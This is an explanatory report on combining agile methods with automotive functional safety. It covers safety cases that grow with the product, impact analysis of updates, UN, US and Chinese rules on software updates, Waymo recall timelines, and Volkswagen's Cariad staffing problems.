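More recent work in the car industry has not settled the question. In *An Exploration of Agile Methods in the Automotive Industry* (2024), Askarpour, Kokaly and Ramesh of General Motors reviewed studies of agile development, not all of them about cars. They found that companies still rely on their own makeshift solutions, and that the number of studies had fallen since 2019. They also cite a survey by the consultancy Kugler Maag in which about 40 per cent of participants reported a lack of management support for and trust in agile work. A team is in a weak position if its managers want features every two weeks but won't let a safety review stop one.

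AI coding assistants may increase the workload for these reviews. *Generation and Verification* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which nine developers at the car supplier AUMOVIO used an assistant on their own production tasks. On average, they rated the improvement in productivity at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, but this is their own impression, and the trial did not examine Scrum. If developers write code faster, independent reviewers and testers have to check more in each sprint, and meeting the definition of done could become the bottleneck.

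### Dozens of teams, suppliers and mixed criticality

SafeScrum and R-Scrum are methods for a single team, but several dozen teams may work on one car. ZVEI names two frameworks that carmakers commonly use to coordinate their teams. In Large-Scale Scrum (LeSS), several teams share one product owner and one backlog. The Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe) adds levels of planning above the teams, and the teams regularly plan several sprints together.

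Steghöfer and colleagues point out that neither framework explicitly supports safety analysis, risk management or certification. SAFe's website offers a white paper on high-assurance software by SAFe's creator, Leffingwell (2017), but a carmaker still has to decide who is responsible for a safety goal that depends on many teams. In the lane-centring example, one team's software has 0.1 seconds to detect the fault and another's has 0.3 seconds to take over. If each took 0.15 seconds longer, the total would be 0.7 seconds and the car would leave its lane, even though neither delay would be dangerous alone.

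Companies often leave such decisions to a central safety group, which can easily become a bottleneck. Suppose 30 teams each finish five safety stories per sprint, and the group needs half an hour for each:

30 × 5 × 0.5 = 75 hours.

That would take one engineer almost the whole two weeks and leave no time for difficult cases. Steghöfer and colleagues suggest dividing the safety argument into modules. Each team would maintain its own module, and the central group would check that the modules fit together. For the backup controller, the central group would manage how the 0.4 seconds are divided and leave the code to the teams. The experts in the focus group used none of the published methods for modular safety cases, apparently because they depend too much on a particular architecture or tool.

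Suppliers are harder to include because a contract may fix the requirements, price and delivery dates. If the carmaker discovers in a sprint that the backup must take over in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.3, renegotiating the contract could take longer than several sprints. ISO 26262 also requires a development interface agreement that states which safety activities each company performs. ZVEI wants the product owner to put the resulting work into the backlog and the safety manager to coordinate it with the other company.

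The carmaker's contract with a supplier could set the interface, the safety duties and a regular delivery date, and leave the order of features open. That would work best if the supplier's component came with a complete safety contract, so that the carmaker didn't need to know how it worked inside. According to Steghöfer and colleagues, carmakers still need full access to a component's design and safety evidence, and there is still no standard way to exchange safety contracts.

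A product with mixed criticality contains both safety-critical and ordinary functions. Steghöfer and colleagues criticise SafeScrum and R-Scrum for assuming that everything is safety-critical, which makes harmless features needlessly expensive. SafeScrum's separate backlogs and fourth question help a team that works on both kinds of function, but an ASIL tag describes a story's purpose, not the code it will affect. For example, a story about recording data for mechanics might be tagged QM because it has no safety purpose, but if the developer puts the recording code in the module that monitors the path, it could delay the alarm. The team should therefore check the tag again once it knows which modules will change. Current tools make this difficult because they generally assign an ASIL to a whole component rather than to individual features or blocks of code.

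### Is this just a V-model with sprints?

Critics argue that the result is no longer agile, because the hazard analysis comes first, the team produces the same documents as before, and an assessor has to approve the product at the end. Maqsood (2022), in *Agile Software Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Systems*, concludes from a literature review that adding the necessary security practices can change an agile process so much that it can no longer be called agile. Similarly, *A Conceptual Model of Agile Software Development*, another literature review, finds that incremental development, in which a team adds one finished part after another, seems to suit safety-critical software better than iterative development, in which it keeps reworking the same part.

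The criticism is partly right, because a safety team can't start with a vague idea and discover the hazards along the way. Even the Stuttgart students found S-Scrum a little less agile than ordinary Scrum. Managers at QUMAS noticed the opposite problem. Planning felt short-sighted because their backlog usually covered only the next two releases.

But how soon a team finds its mistakes, and whether it can still correct them, matters more than the name. In the example, the team discovered the shared clock on day 5 and the repeated path by day 7. In a sequential project, it might not have found either until integration testing, after suppliers had built the hardware. QUMAS estimates that it can deliver a customer's requested change in five to six weeks, which it could not have done with one release audit a year.

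The critics are right about companies that freeze all the requirements, write the code in two-week sprints and leave safety analysis and testing until the end. These companies hold Scrum meetings but learn nothing from their sprints that they can act on. They would gain more from changing when they test and review their work than from adopting Scrum's roles. Myklebust and colleagues list safety stories, the four daily questions, a definition of done and test-first development among the practices that also work in traditional projects.

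## What must be shown and approved again before each release?

Before each release, a company has to show again that every safety claim the change could affect still holds. It may also need official permission, depending on where the cars are and what the update changes. In the United States, no regulator has to approve a software update in advance, so the pace of releases there depends on how quickly engineers can produce the evidence. In China and in countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, approval can add a delay when an update changes an approved driving function. A team that does its safety work in every sprint already has much of the evidence, but still has to fit it into the safety case.

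### A safety case that grows with the product

Loba and colleagues observe that engineers in the car industry often write the safety case last. This creates the bias towards available evidence described earlier, and the writers may have to redesign much of the argument at the last moment. At the first update, they also have to work out which parts of a long document are now wrong.

Loba and colleagues prefer an approach from Tim Kelly, who wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of York on safety cases. In Kelly's version, the safety case passes through three stages:

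- The preliminary safety case exists once engineers have defined and reviewed the system requirements.
- The interim safety case follows the first design and the first validation work.
- The operational safety case is ready before the product enters service, and contains complete evidence that the system meets its requirements.

For the backup steering controller in the earlier sprint example, the preliminary version would contain the claim that the car stays in its lane if the backup takes over within 0.4 seconds, and a list of the tests needed to prove it. The interim version would add the takeover time measured on the test bench, 0.38 seconds, and the operational version would add results with the real controller and steering.

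Suppose the real controller then takes 0.5 seconds. It fails the 0.4-second requirement, but by the earlier formula the car drifts 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 metres, and its wheels are 0.8 metres from the marking. The safety case records why the engineers chose 0.4 seconds, so they can decide whether to accept a smaller margin or improve the controller. If they wrote the argument only at the end, they might first have to reconstruct that reasoning.

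A growing safety case creates extra work, because engineers write arguments for designs that they later abandon. This work is usually worth doing in a project that will release updates for years, since the team has to learn how to revise the argument anyway.

### A truck that leaves its ODD

Loba and colleagues turn this idea into a life cycle for the safety argument and illustrate it with an automated truck that drives between freight depots. The truck may use motorways and slip roads but not in heavy snowfall. If it leaves this ODD, perhaps because snow starts to fall, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. They draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim down into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. In words, it looks roughly like this:

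- Claim 1: The truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD.
  - Claim 1.1: The truck determines the conditions around it correctly.
    - Claim 1.1.1: It determines the type of road correctly.
    - Claim 1.1.2: It determines the snowfall correctly.
  - Claim 1.2: It recognises from these conditions that it has left the ODD.
  - Claim 1.3: It then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The life cycle has three phases. In the first, baselining, the company prepares a general template that would suit many automated vehicles. Here the template contains only claims 1, 1.1 and 1.2.

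In the second phase, evolution, engineers adapt the template to their own vehicle through a long series of revisions. They fill in general claims with specific ones, such as claims about road type and snowfall. They also delete claims that don't apply and add ones the template lacks, such as Claim 1.3. Without it, a truck could detect the snow, correctly determine that it had left its ODD and keep driving without making anything in the argument false. Because this omission is so serious, the company should also correct the template before another project uses it.

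The third phase, continuous maintenance, begins when the truck enters commercial service. Engineers monitor the safety performance indicators, including how often a minimal risk manoeuvre ends in a safe state. When an indicator crosses its threshold, they look for the cause. The truck may have a weakness, or the threshold may have been based on a poor assumption, in which case they can adjust the threshold.

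Loba and colleagues expect various indicators to cross their thresholds early in commercial service without requiring changes to the safety argument's structure. That is plausible, but raising a threshold is also an easy way to hide a real problem, so someone outside the development team should approve each adjustment. Loba and colleagues also insist that the argument must remain valid the whole time vehicles are in service. If the truck turns out to be bad at detecting snow, the company must restrict its operation immediately rather than wait for the next release.

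The truck is a deliberately small example, and no company has yet reported using the life cycle for a series of real releases.

### Which claims a perception update reopens

Suppose the truck does miss too much heavy snowfall, and the team retrains the neural network that estimates snowfall from camera images. The rest of the software stays the same. The argument shows where to look:

| Claim | After the update |
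|---|---|
| 1.1.2: Snowfall | Reopened, because the test results belong to the old network |
| 1.1.1: Type of road | Stands if the truck reads the road type from a map, but reopened if the same network supplies it |
| 1.2: Recognising the exit | Stands if the new network reports snowfall in the same units and just as quickly |
| 1.3: Minimal risk manoeuvre | The test results stand, but engineers must check how often the truck will now need the manoeuvre |
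| 1: No unreasonable risk | Reviewed again, because it depends on all the others |

For claim 1.1.2, engineers can replay old recordings through the new network, because the network does not affect what the camera saw. If the network misses none of 300 separate heavy snowfalls, the earlier formula puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate at 1 per cent. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. A company with a good archive could run this test in a day, but one without might have to wait until winter to record enough snowfalls.

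Claim 1.3 is easier to overlook. Suppose the old network triggered 20 minimal risk manoeuvres a month across the fleet, and one in 100 left a truck standing in a live traffic lane, or one truck every five months. The new network also reacts to light snow and triggers 60 manoeuvres a month, so three trucks stop in a live lane every five months. The code for the manoeuvre is unchanged and its success rate is still 99 per cent, but the risk of stopping in a live lane has tripled. An impact analysis that covered only changed code would miss this increase.

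If the network also recognises lanes and vehicles, updating it means reviewing much more of the safety case again than these five lines. This is a good reason to keep separate networks for separate claims where computing power allows, although a single large network may give better perception.

### What the research offers

The 2025 review by Nouri and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and Volvo Cars collects what researchers and companies have proposed for this problem. It covers DevOps, in which a company develops, releases and monitors software in a continuous loop, and uses the term "DevSafeOps" for a loop that includes the safety work.

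Nouri and colleagues searched ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Google Scholar for texts that mentioned safety, ISO 26262 or SOTIF, DevOps or its machine learning equivalent, and self-driving vehicles. They extracted 319 studies, about 60 of which appear in the review's tables of challenges and solutions. They also read the voluntary safety reports that developers of automated vehicles publish through NHTSA. They sorted the problems into 11 groups:

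| Challenge | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Safety experts work apart from developers | Put a quality assurer with safety knowledge in the team |
| Requirements change in every iteration | Use data alongside written requirements |
| Engineers update safety analyses separately and by hand | Link the analyses to each other and to field data; use language models for drafts |
| The architecture changes more slowly than the software | Separate programs with hypervisors and containers |
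| Full testing takes too long | Simulation, shadow mode, limited releases and automated tests |
| Vehicles meet unforeseen conditions in service | Monitor risk while driving; record and report incidents |
| The safety case goes out of date | Update it continuously, divide it into modules and define safety contracts |
| Assessors start late | Carry out assessment alongside development |
| Every change needs an impact analysis | Automation, models of the system and better trace links |
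| Safety tools lag behind programming tools | Connect the tools so that they can exchange data |
| Safety and cybersecurity measures can conflict | Engineer both together |

The review lists 26 solutions. Eight concern the safety case, but only one, from a single paper, concerns certification and assessment. Researchers have thus given much more thought to producing evidence quickly than to getting somebody outside the project to accept it quickly.

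Some of the proposals also depend on others. A tool can check whether a change breaks the safety argument only if the argument, the design and the test results are machine-readable. A program could then check whether each claim has evidence and whether the tests reached the required coverage, which would leave assessors more time to judge whether the argument is convincing. In one study, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, drafted safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, and the researchers gave it an A for its command of the notation. Nouri and colleagues still want engineers to review such drafts. That seems right, because a draft can read well even when the tests it refers to don't support its claims.

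Company reports give some idea of how fast development can be. Kodiak, which develops automated trucks, compares each week's latest build with its current stable version and adopts the new build if it is significantly safer. AutoX, a robotaxi company, said its simulation and test benches let it update its software within two days. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither figure shows how long a full update of the safety case took. Nouri and colleagues noticed that such reports say a lot about testing but little about requirements and hazard analysis. Torc, for example, describes how it widens its ODD step by step but doesn't explain what each step does to the safety requirements.

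The review found no study that replaced safety requirements with data at any level of the V. Existing standards don't cover software that keeps learning without restriction while the car is in use. The studies contain no disagreements about each other's challenges or solutions, which probably means that few people have tested the proposals, since engineers who do usually find something to disagree about. The earlier two-week estimate for a bug fix comes from one source, and Nouri and colleagues expect new features and wider ODDs to take longer.

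### A separate gate for updates

A doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) fits this work into a carmaker's normal schedule. Erz (2026), in *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, combines functional safety and SOTIF under the heading of operational safety, and replaces the usual "finished" or "unfinished" for each work product with four maturity levels. Each level corresponds to a generation of prototypes and to a permission to drive:

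| Level | State of the work products | Permitted driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The structure exists, and the authors have marked what is missing | Test track |
| 2 | The core content is ready for review | Public roads, for expert drivers and endurance tests |
| 3 | The content is complete and verified, with no critical findings open | Public roads in general |
| 4 | Independent reviews are complete, and the company has released the product | Customers' cars |

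At level 2, the team may still lack some safety mechanisms if it uses other measures instead, such as letting only specially trained drivers use the car or limiting how hard an unproven emergency brake can slow it. By level 3, these substitutes must no longer be necessary.

Each iteration aims to raise a work product by one level, and the product as a whole is rated at the level of its lowest work product. If nine work products have reached level 4 and the hazard analysis is at level 2, the product is at level 2. A team therefore cannot make up for a weak hazard analysis with excellent test reports.

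The process runs through a 48-month vehicle programme, and teams can add as many intermediate releases as they need. Erz adds a gate for updates after the start of production. To pass it, the company must revise the safety case, report the test results and formally release the change. An impact analysis determines how much of the process the team must repeat. For instance, a change might start at level 3, so the team repeats only the last steps. For some changes, good test results may be enough without another independent review.

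A carmaker needs this flexibility to release more than one or two updates a year. But it means that whoever writes the impact analysis can save the project weeks of work by concluding that a change is minor. A company would be wise to have someone independent check at least a sample of these decisions.

Erz applied the process to a level 4 motorway pilot using models and simulation but did not take an update through the gate. The thesis gives the duration of an update only as "x months". Erz is now working on introducing the approach at BMW, so practical results may follow.

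### UN rules: when an update needs a new approval

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, including Japan and the members of the European Union, manufacturers need type approval, which means an authority checks a type of vehicle against each regulation before the manufacturer may sell it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), extends this system to software updates and has been in force since 22 January 2021. The manufacturer needs an approved management system for updates and has to assess whether each update affects an existing approval. The rules also apply to updates that a mechanic installs by cable, as the software company itemis points out.

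Regulation 156 does not require official approval of every update. The manufacturer's assessment can lead to one of two results:

- If the update leaves everything relevant to the approvals unchanged, the manufacturer documents this and may release it.
- If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer needs an extension of that approval or a new one.

Changing the colour of the navigation screen clearly requires no further approval, but raising the top speed of an approved lane-keeping system from 60 to 130 km/h does. A correction that makes the torque check work as specified will probably not need an extension. The retrained snowfall network is harder to classify because it is meant to improve an approved function without changing its description. The manufacturer makes the first assessment and has an obvious interest in finding that no approval is needed.

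Authorities can track the results through the RXSWIN, an identification number for the software relevant to a particular regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so software for lane-keeping systems under Regulation 157 has an R157SWIN. The RXSWIN changes when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, an interpretation of the amended regulation requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when it updates cars already on the road, unless it plans no software updates for that system.

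Updating cars that are already registered raises a further legal problem, because type approval law covers new vehicles while national registration law governs those in use. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise these laws so that manufacturers could install approval-relevant updates after registration. In May 2026, UN experts reviewed proposals on how long approvals remain valid but had not yet settled how to number approvals for software updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also reports that several national delegations have opposed automatic recognition of each other's certificates for update management systems.

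ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, describes how to organise software updates, from preparing the package to running the campaign that delivers it. A company can use it to build the management system that Regulation 156 requires, but following the standard does not replace an approval.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

The global rules that the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 require manufacturers to show, using a safety case and a safety management system, that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The European Union's 2022 rules for automated vehicles already require a safety argument for type approval.

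The new regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027, and would take effect on the date of its adoption. CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, had expected the rules to apply from around late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation has the provisional number 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles.

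Once it applies, a company with an out-of-date safety case will have a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the authority will have based its approval on that safety case. A record of which claims must be shown again after an update could help both sides agree on what the authority needs to re-examine.

The forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes it for Canadian readers. Countries must write a global technical regulation into their own law before it binds manufacturers. Sandhu and colleagues expect Canada to update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years.

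### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle or its software updates in advance. If a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must remedy the defect and report a recall to NHTSA, even if the remedy is an over-the-air update.

A recall can come after the fix. Waymo released software on 20 August 2025 that could make its robotaxis drive past stopped school buses. One car drove past a stopped bus on 22 September, and Waymo released a fix on 5 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. All 3,067 affected cars had the fix by 17 November, but NHTSA didn't announce the recall until 11 December, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Another Waymo recall, for collisions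 with gates and chains, covered software older than the 7 November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*.

In the school bus case, the recall covered only software from the August release onwards, so that release probably introduced the fault. Frequent releases give a company more opportunities both to correct faults and to add them.

American states can still decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California, for example, barred Waymo from its motorways on 11 November 2026. A state can therefore stop a service after a bad release, even though it did not examine that release beforehand.

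China has tightened its rules since 2025. On 25 February 2025, the industry ministry (MIIT) and the market regulator (SAMR) issued a joint notice on approval, recalls and over-the-air updates for cars with level 2 driver assistance. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, by the law firm CMS, summarises the notice. The official guide attached to the notice requires manufacturers to be able to manage functional safety, SOTIF and updates, and to monitor and report safety incidents.

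In a later draft, SAMR (2025) prohibited companies from starting an update before filing it with the authorities, sending customers software that they have not tested enough, or using an update to hide a defect. Filing is less demanding than getting approval, because the company submits documents but doesn't necessarily wait for a decision. AutoTechInsight's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates* reported that companies would need approval for updates related to autonomous driving.

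A mandatory standard for driver assistance will add technical requirements when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It includes requirements for the functions, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

| Place | Before an update to a driving function | If a defect appears later |
|---|---|---|
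| Countries that apply UN regulations | The manufacturer assesses the update; an authority must extend or renew the approval if the update affects it | The correction is itself an update and needs the same assessment |
| United States | No federal approval | The manufacturer reports a recall; a state may restrict driverless operation |
| China | Filing for driver assistance; approval for autonomous driving | The regulator can investigate and require a recall |

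### Seventy-nine days: Waymo's construction-zone recall

Waymo's recall of 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 shows how long a correction can take when nobody has to approve it. The cars could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Either they failed to recognise the zone or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) adds the dates of Waymo's first report and the regulator's reply:

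| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 0 | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a construction zone |
| 19 April | 8 | The same thing happens five more times in Phoenix |
| 20 April | 9 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins to review the events, and restricts motorway driving until operational measures are in place |
| 18 May | 37 | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into closed lanes |
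| 19 May | 38 | The committee restricts motorway driving again |
| 1 June | 51 | Waymo's Safety Board asks for more information |
| 8 June | 58 | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 June | 62 | Waymo reports the recall to NHTSA |
| 16 June | 66 | Waymo begins to update the cars |
| 17 June | 67 | NHTSA acknowledges the report |
| 25 June | 75 | Waymo begins to return to motorways |
| 29 June | 79 | All cars capable of driverless operation have the new software |

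Waymo restricted the service one day after the events near San Francisco, began the update after 29 days and finished it after 42. NHTSA's letter only acknowledged the recall and arrived a day after the first cars received the software, so Waymo spent none of the 29 days waiting for official approval. It spent that time finding the causes, changing the software and deciding what to do, although the chronology doesn't show how long each took.

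Waymo spent the final 13 days delivering the update to fewer than 4,000 cars, all of which it owns. A carmaker with millions of privately owned cars would also have to inform the owners, some of whom would delay installing the update.

The fastest response was to narrow the ODD. Waymo did this even faster after an empty robotaxi drove into a flooded section of road on 20 April 2026. That same day, it excluded places and times with a high risk of flooding, but it was still developing the final remedy on 6 May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A narrower ODD usually reopens few safety claims because the car does less than before. It needs almost no new evidence about driving, as long as the car stays within the new limits.

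The June update did not solve the whole problem. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo filed two more recalls in November, days after the California ban. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, they covered 4,488 cars, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. Some cars had again entered closed motorway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy.

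The causes in November may have differed from those in June, but the evidence Waymo relied on to return to motorways on 25 June evidently did not cover enough kinds of closure. An outside examiner might have asked for evidence on more kinds, or might have accepted the same tests. Either way, the review would have kept the improved software out of the cars for longer.

### Evidence or approval: which sets the pace?

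The need for engineering evidence usually limits how often a company can release driving software. Every release needs this evidence in every country, but only some releases need official approval. In the United States, evidence is practically the only limit before a release. Under Regulation 156, it is also the limit for updates that do not affect the approvals. Approval is more likely to be the limit when a company adds a function, widens the ODD or changes the behaviour that an authority has examined.

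Approval also delays each release more than it reduces the number of releases. Suppose the evidence for each release takes four weeks and the approval another eight. Drivers then receive each release twelve weeks after the team has finished the code. If the authority can examine several applications at once, the company can still release every four weeks. If the authority finishes one application before it opens the next, approval limits the company to one release every eight weeks.

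A twelve-week wait for approval is an inconvenience for a new comfort feature but far too long for a dangerous fault. More frequent releases don't help, because each one waits just as long. The company therefore needs a way to restrict or switch off the function within a day, as Waymo did. Before the first release, it should prepare and test this restriction and find out whether the restriction itself would need approval.

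A carmaker that sells in several regions can plan its releases around these differences. It could group the changes that need approval into two releases a year and send out other corrections every month. This works only if engineers can reliably tell the two kinds of change apart, so the impact analysis matters for the approval schedule as well as for safety. If they have kept the safety case up to date, they could begin each month with the few claims that the change reopens, rather than search the whole argument as they would have to with a safety case written late.

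## Do carmakers have the staff for this way of working?

Carmakers can probably get enough programmers by hiring them or by buying software from partners. They are more likely to run short of engineers who know both safety and agile development, and of independent assessors to review the work. The main evidence on programmers is Volkswagen's software company, Cariad, which employed thousands of people and still delivered late. The evidence for the two shortages is mostly workload calculations, because the job figures reported for Cariad don't separate safety engineers or assessors from other staff.

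### Three different shortages

A carmaker that complains of a lack of software staff could mean any of three things:

- It has too few software engineers to write and maintain the code and its tests. It can recruit them from other industries, where practices such as continuous integration are much the same.
- It has too few engineers who know both safety and agile work. Such an engineer can tell during a sprint whether a story reopens the hazard analysis, and can write the safety requirement and its test together with the developers. A programmer from a phone company would first have to learn ISO 26262, and a safety engineer used to one release a year would have to learn to work in small steps.
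- It has too few independent assessors. They need much of the same knowledge but must also be independent of the project, so the company can't borrow them from the team that built the function.

Each shortage delays work at a different point. Without enough programmers, stories stay in the backlog. Without enough safety knowledge, developers write the code but can't finish the story because nobody has updated the safety analysis. Without enough assessors, finished work waits for review. A carmaker can therefore identify its shortage by measuring how long stories wait at each stage, even if it has never counted vacancies by skill.

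### Who reviews 260 increments a year?

A team on two-week sprints completes 26 sprints a year, so ten teams produce

10 × 26 = 260 increments.

Suppose an independent reviewer spends one day on each. Someone with 30 days of leave and 10 public holidays works 52 × 5 − 40 = 220 days a year, so one reviewer is not enough even without any illness or training. ISO 26262 doesn't require a day of independent review for every sprint, and the workload depends heavily on what the company decides to review:

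| Invented review policy | Days per year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One day for every increment | 260 | 1.2 |
| The same, but a quarter of the increments need another half day after corrections | 292.5 | 1.3 |
| Half a day for every increment, as at the Irish software company QUMAS | 130 | 0.6 |
| One day for the 40 per cent that affect safety, one hour for the rest | 123.5 | 0.6 |

None of these numbers looks alarming for a large company. The difficulties are timing and specialist knowledge.

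If all ten teams finish on the same Friday, a single reviewer needs the next ten working days to review their work. The teams wait 5.5 working days on average, and the last one gets its findings just as its next sprint ends. A second reviewer cuts the average wait to three days. If the teams instead stagger their sprints so that one finishes each working day, a single reviewer can give every team an answer on the next working day. Staggering is therefore better than hiring a second reviewer, except that nobody covers for the single reviewer during holidays. But teams whose software has to work together usually want to finish at the same time.

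Reviewers also can't judge work in every field. Suppose the ten teams work in five fields, such as steering, braking, perception, path planning and driver monitoring, and each field needs its own expert. Each expert would spend only 52 days a year on reviews, about a quarter of a full-time job, but the company would need five experts, or ten if each has a deputy. The company may have plenty of people who understand steering, but most of them work on the steering software and so can't review it independently. A small company could instead pay an outside assessment firm for a few days a month.

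The last policy in the table saves more than half of the work, but only if someone can reliably tell which increments affect safety. That takes an engineer who knows both safety and the code, so saving assessors' time increases the demand for such engineers.

### Cariad: plenty of people, late software

Herbert Diess, then Volkswagen's chief executive, brought the group's software developers together in 2019 in the organisation that became Cariad. Volkswagen wanted a single software platform for brands such as VW, Audi and Porsche. There was talk of 10,000 employees and of Europe's second-largest software company, according to *Volkswagen und seine schwierige Softwaretochter*, a June 2026 article in the Walsroder Zeitung. Missing or late software then delayed new models by years and cost Volkswagen many billions of euros. Diess lost his job mainly because of these problems.

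The newspaper blames the way Volkswagen set up the company. The staff came from many subsidiaries and sites and did not work well together, and large numbers of requirements came in from across the group. *再裁1000人！大众集团旗下CARIAD开启新一轮“瘦身”，2025年经营亏损超20亿欧元* (刘, 2026) reports that Oliver Blume, who succeeded Diess, has said Volkswagen gave Cariad too many tasks at the start. In Scrum terms, Cariad seems to have lacked a product owner with the power to refuse a request. Accepting too many requests can also add safety work. If four brands each want their own version of lane centring, engineers have to maintain four sets of requirements and trace links, and four versions of much of the safety case, even if most of the code is shared.

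Cariad's workforce fell from about 6,500 in 2023 to about 4,300 in October 2026, according to 刘's article. Part of the reduction comes from a programme that Cariad announced in March 2025. Eurofound, the EU agency that records large restructurings, lists 1,600 to 1,700 job losses by the end of 2026, nearly 30 per cent of the staff. The losses mainly affect administrative and coordination roles. Cariad had an operating loss of €2.18 billion on revenue of €1.78 billion in 2025, compared with a loss of €2.43 billion the year before.

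Cariad is set to cut more jobs, but reports differ on how many. The German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported on 30 September 2026 that Cariad would cut another 1,000 jobs and reduce investment by €6.1 billion between 2027 and 2031, according to 金融界's *消息称大众CARIAD拟进一步裁员1000人，未来5年削减61亿欧元投资* (2026). ntv's *Sparkurs bei VW-Tochter* (2026) also gives about 1,000 jobs, or one in four, and says it is unclear how Cariad will make the cuts. Schwuchow's *Volkswagen stellt sich bei Software (mal wieder) neu auf* (2026) cites the trade paper Automobilwoche for a cut of 1,600 jobs, with 200 new ones in AI. The smaller cut would leave about 3,300 employees and the larger 2,900.

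The larger figure may come from a later version of the plan, or somebody may have confused the plan with the 2025 programme, which was that size. Cariad was expected to present the plan in December 2026.

### More than 1,000 experts and €1.5 billion

The clearest evidence that a large staff isn't enough is Cariad's alliance with Bosch, the world's largest car supplier. They began developing driver assistance and automated driving together in 2022. *Volkswagen to end Bosch automated driving alliance* (Vimal, 2026) summarises a report in the newspaper BILD that the alliance involved more than 1,000 experts and cost Volkswagen about €1.5 billion. Internal assessments reportedly found that the technology was less advanced than planned. Volkswagen considered itself behind its competitors in "level 2++" systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel in cities but still require them to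 watch the road. It decided to buy one, which would save almost €1 billion between 2027 and 2031.

Volkswagen Group's own account, *Bosch and CARIAD deliver Level 2 driving system for the mass market*, is more positive. It describes a finished level 2 system that allows hands-free driving in some situations. Bosch and CARIAD collected data with up to 1,500 vehicles around the world, and both companies keep access to the shared data and intellectual property. Both accounts can be true, because a system can be good enough for the mass market and still fall behind in city traffic.

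About 500 Cariad employees who worked on the Bosch project are the most likely to lose their jobs in the new round of job cuts, according to the Handelsblatt report. This could become a safety problem because cars with the level 2 system may be on the road for 15 years, and Volkswagen will have to correct faults in them and keep the safety case up to date. It still has the data and the code, but if the people who chose a torque limit or a reaction time have left, their successors may not know which changes are safe. The company should at least check that the safety case records why these values were chosen before those people leave.

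### Who writes the software now?

Volkswagen increasingly relies on partners. *German giant Volkswagen bets on upstart Rivian to save its flailing EV* (Pernelle, 2024) reports that Volkswagen sealed a joint venture in November 2024 with Rivian, a Californian maker of electric cars, to develop the operating system for Volkswagen's battery-powered cars. The joint venture also took over Cariad's planned electronic architecture (the layout of a car's computers and the connections between them) and renamed it from "E3 2.0" to "SDV 1.0", according to All About Industries' *E/E Architecture Volkswagen and Cariad*. The trade site EVMagz reports that the joint venture has grown from 900 to 1,300 employees, so some of the jobs lost at Cariad have in effect moved to another company.

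Volkswagen worked with the carmaker Xpeng to develop a different architecture for China. The first car to use it went into production on 31 December 2025, after 18 months of development led by a Chinese team. Volkswagen plans a new version of the architecture every two years. Carizon, a joint venture between Cariad and the Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics, has developed a driver assistance system that Volkswagen planned to put into seven new electric models from the third quarter of 2026. The group's first level 3 system could follow in the second half of 2027.

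Carizon was still advertising for software and algorithm engineers in October 2026, just after news of further cuts at Cariad. Other European carmakers also seem to be expanding their software teams in China while they cut jobs and close plants (Huang, 2026, *European automakers expand China software teams amid layoffs*). Volkswagen alone plans to cut 100,000 jobs by the end of the decade, half of which it had already agreed, though most of these are presumably not software jobs (Ford and Tamsut, 2026, *Volkswagen to cut 100,000 jobs by end of decade*).

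If companies are dismissing software staff in one country and hiring them in another, their reasons are more likely to be cost, speed and closeness to Chinese customers than a worldwide shortage of programmers. A larger team in China doesn't automatically help with a car for Europe, because someone still has to connect that team's test results to European requirements and answer the approval authority's questions.

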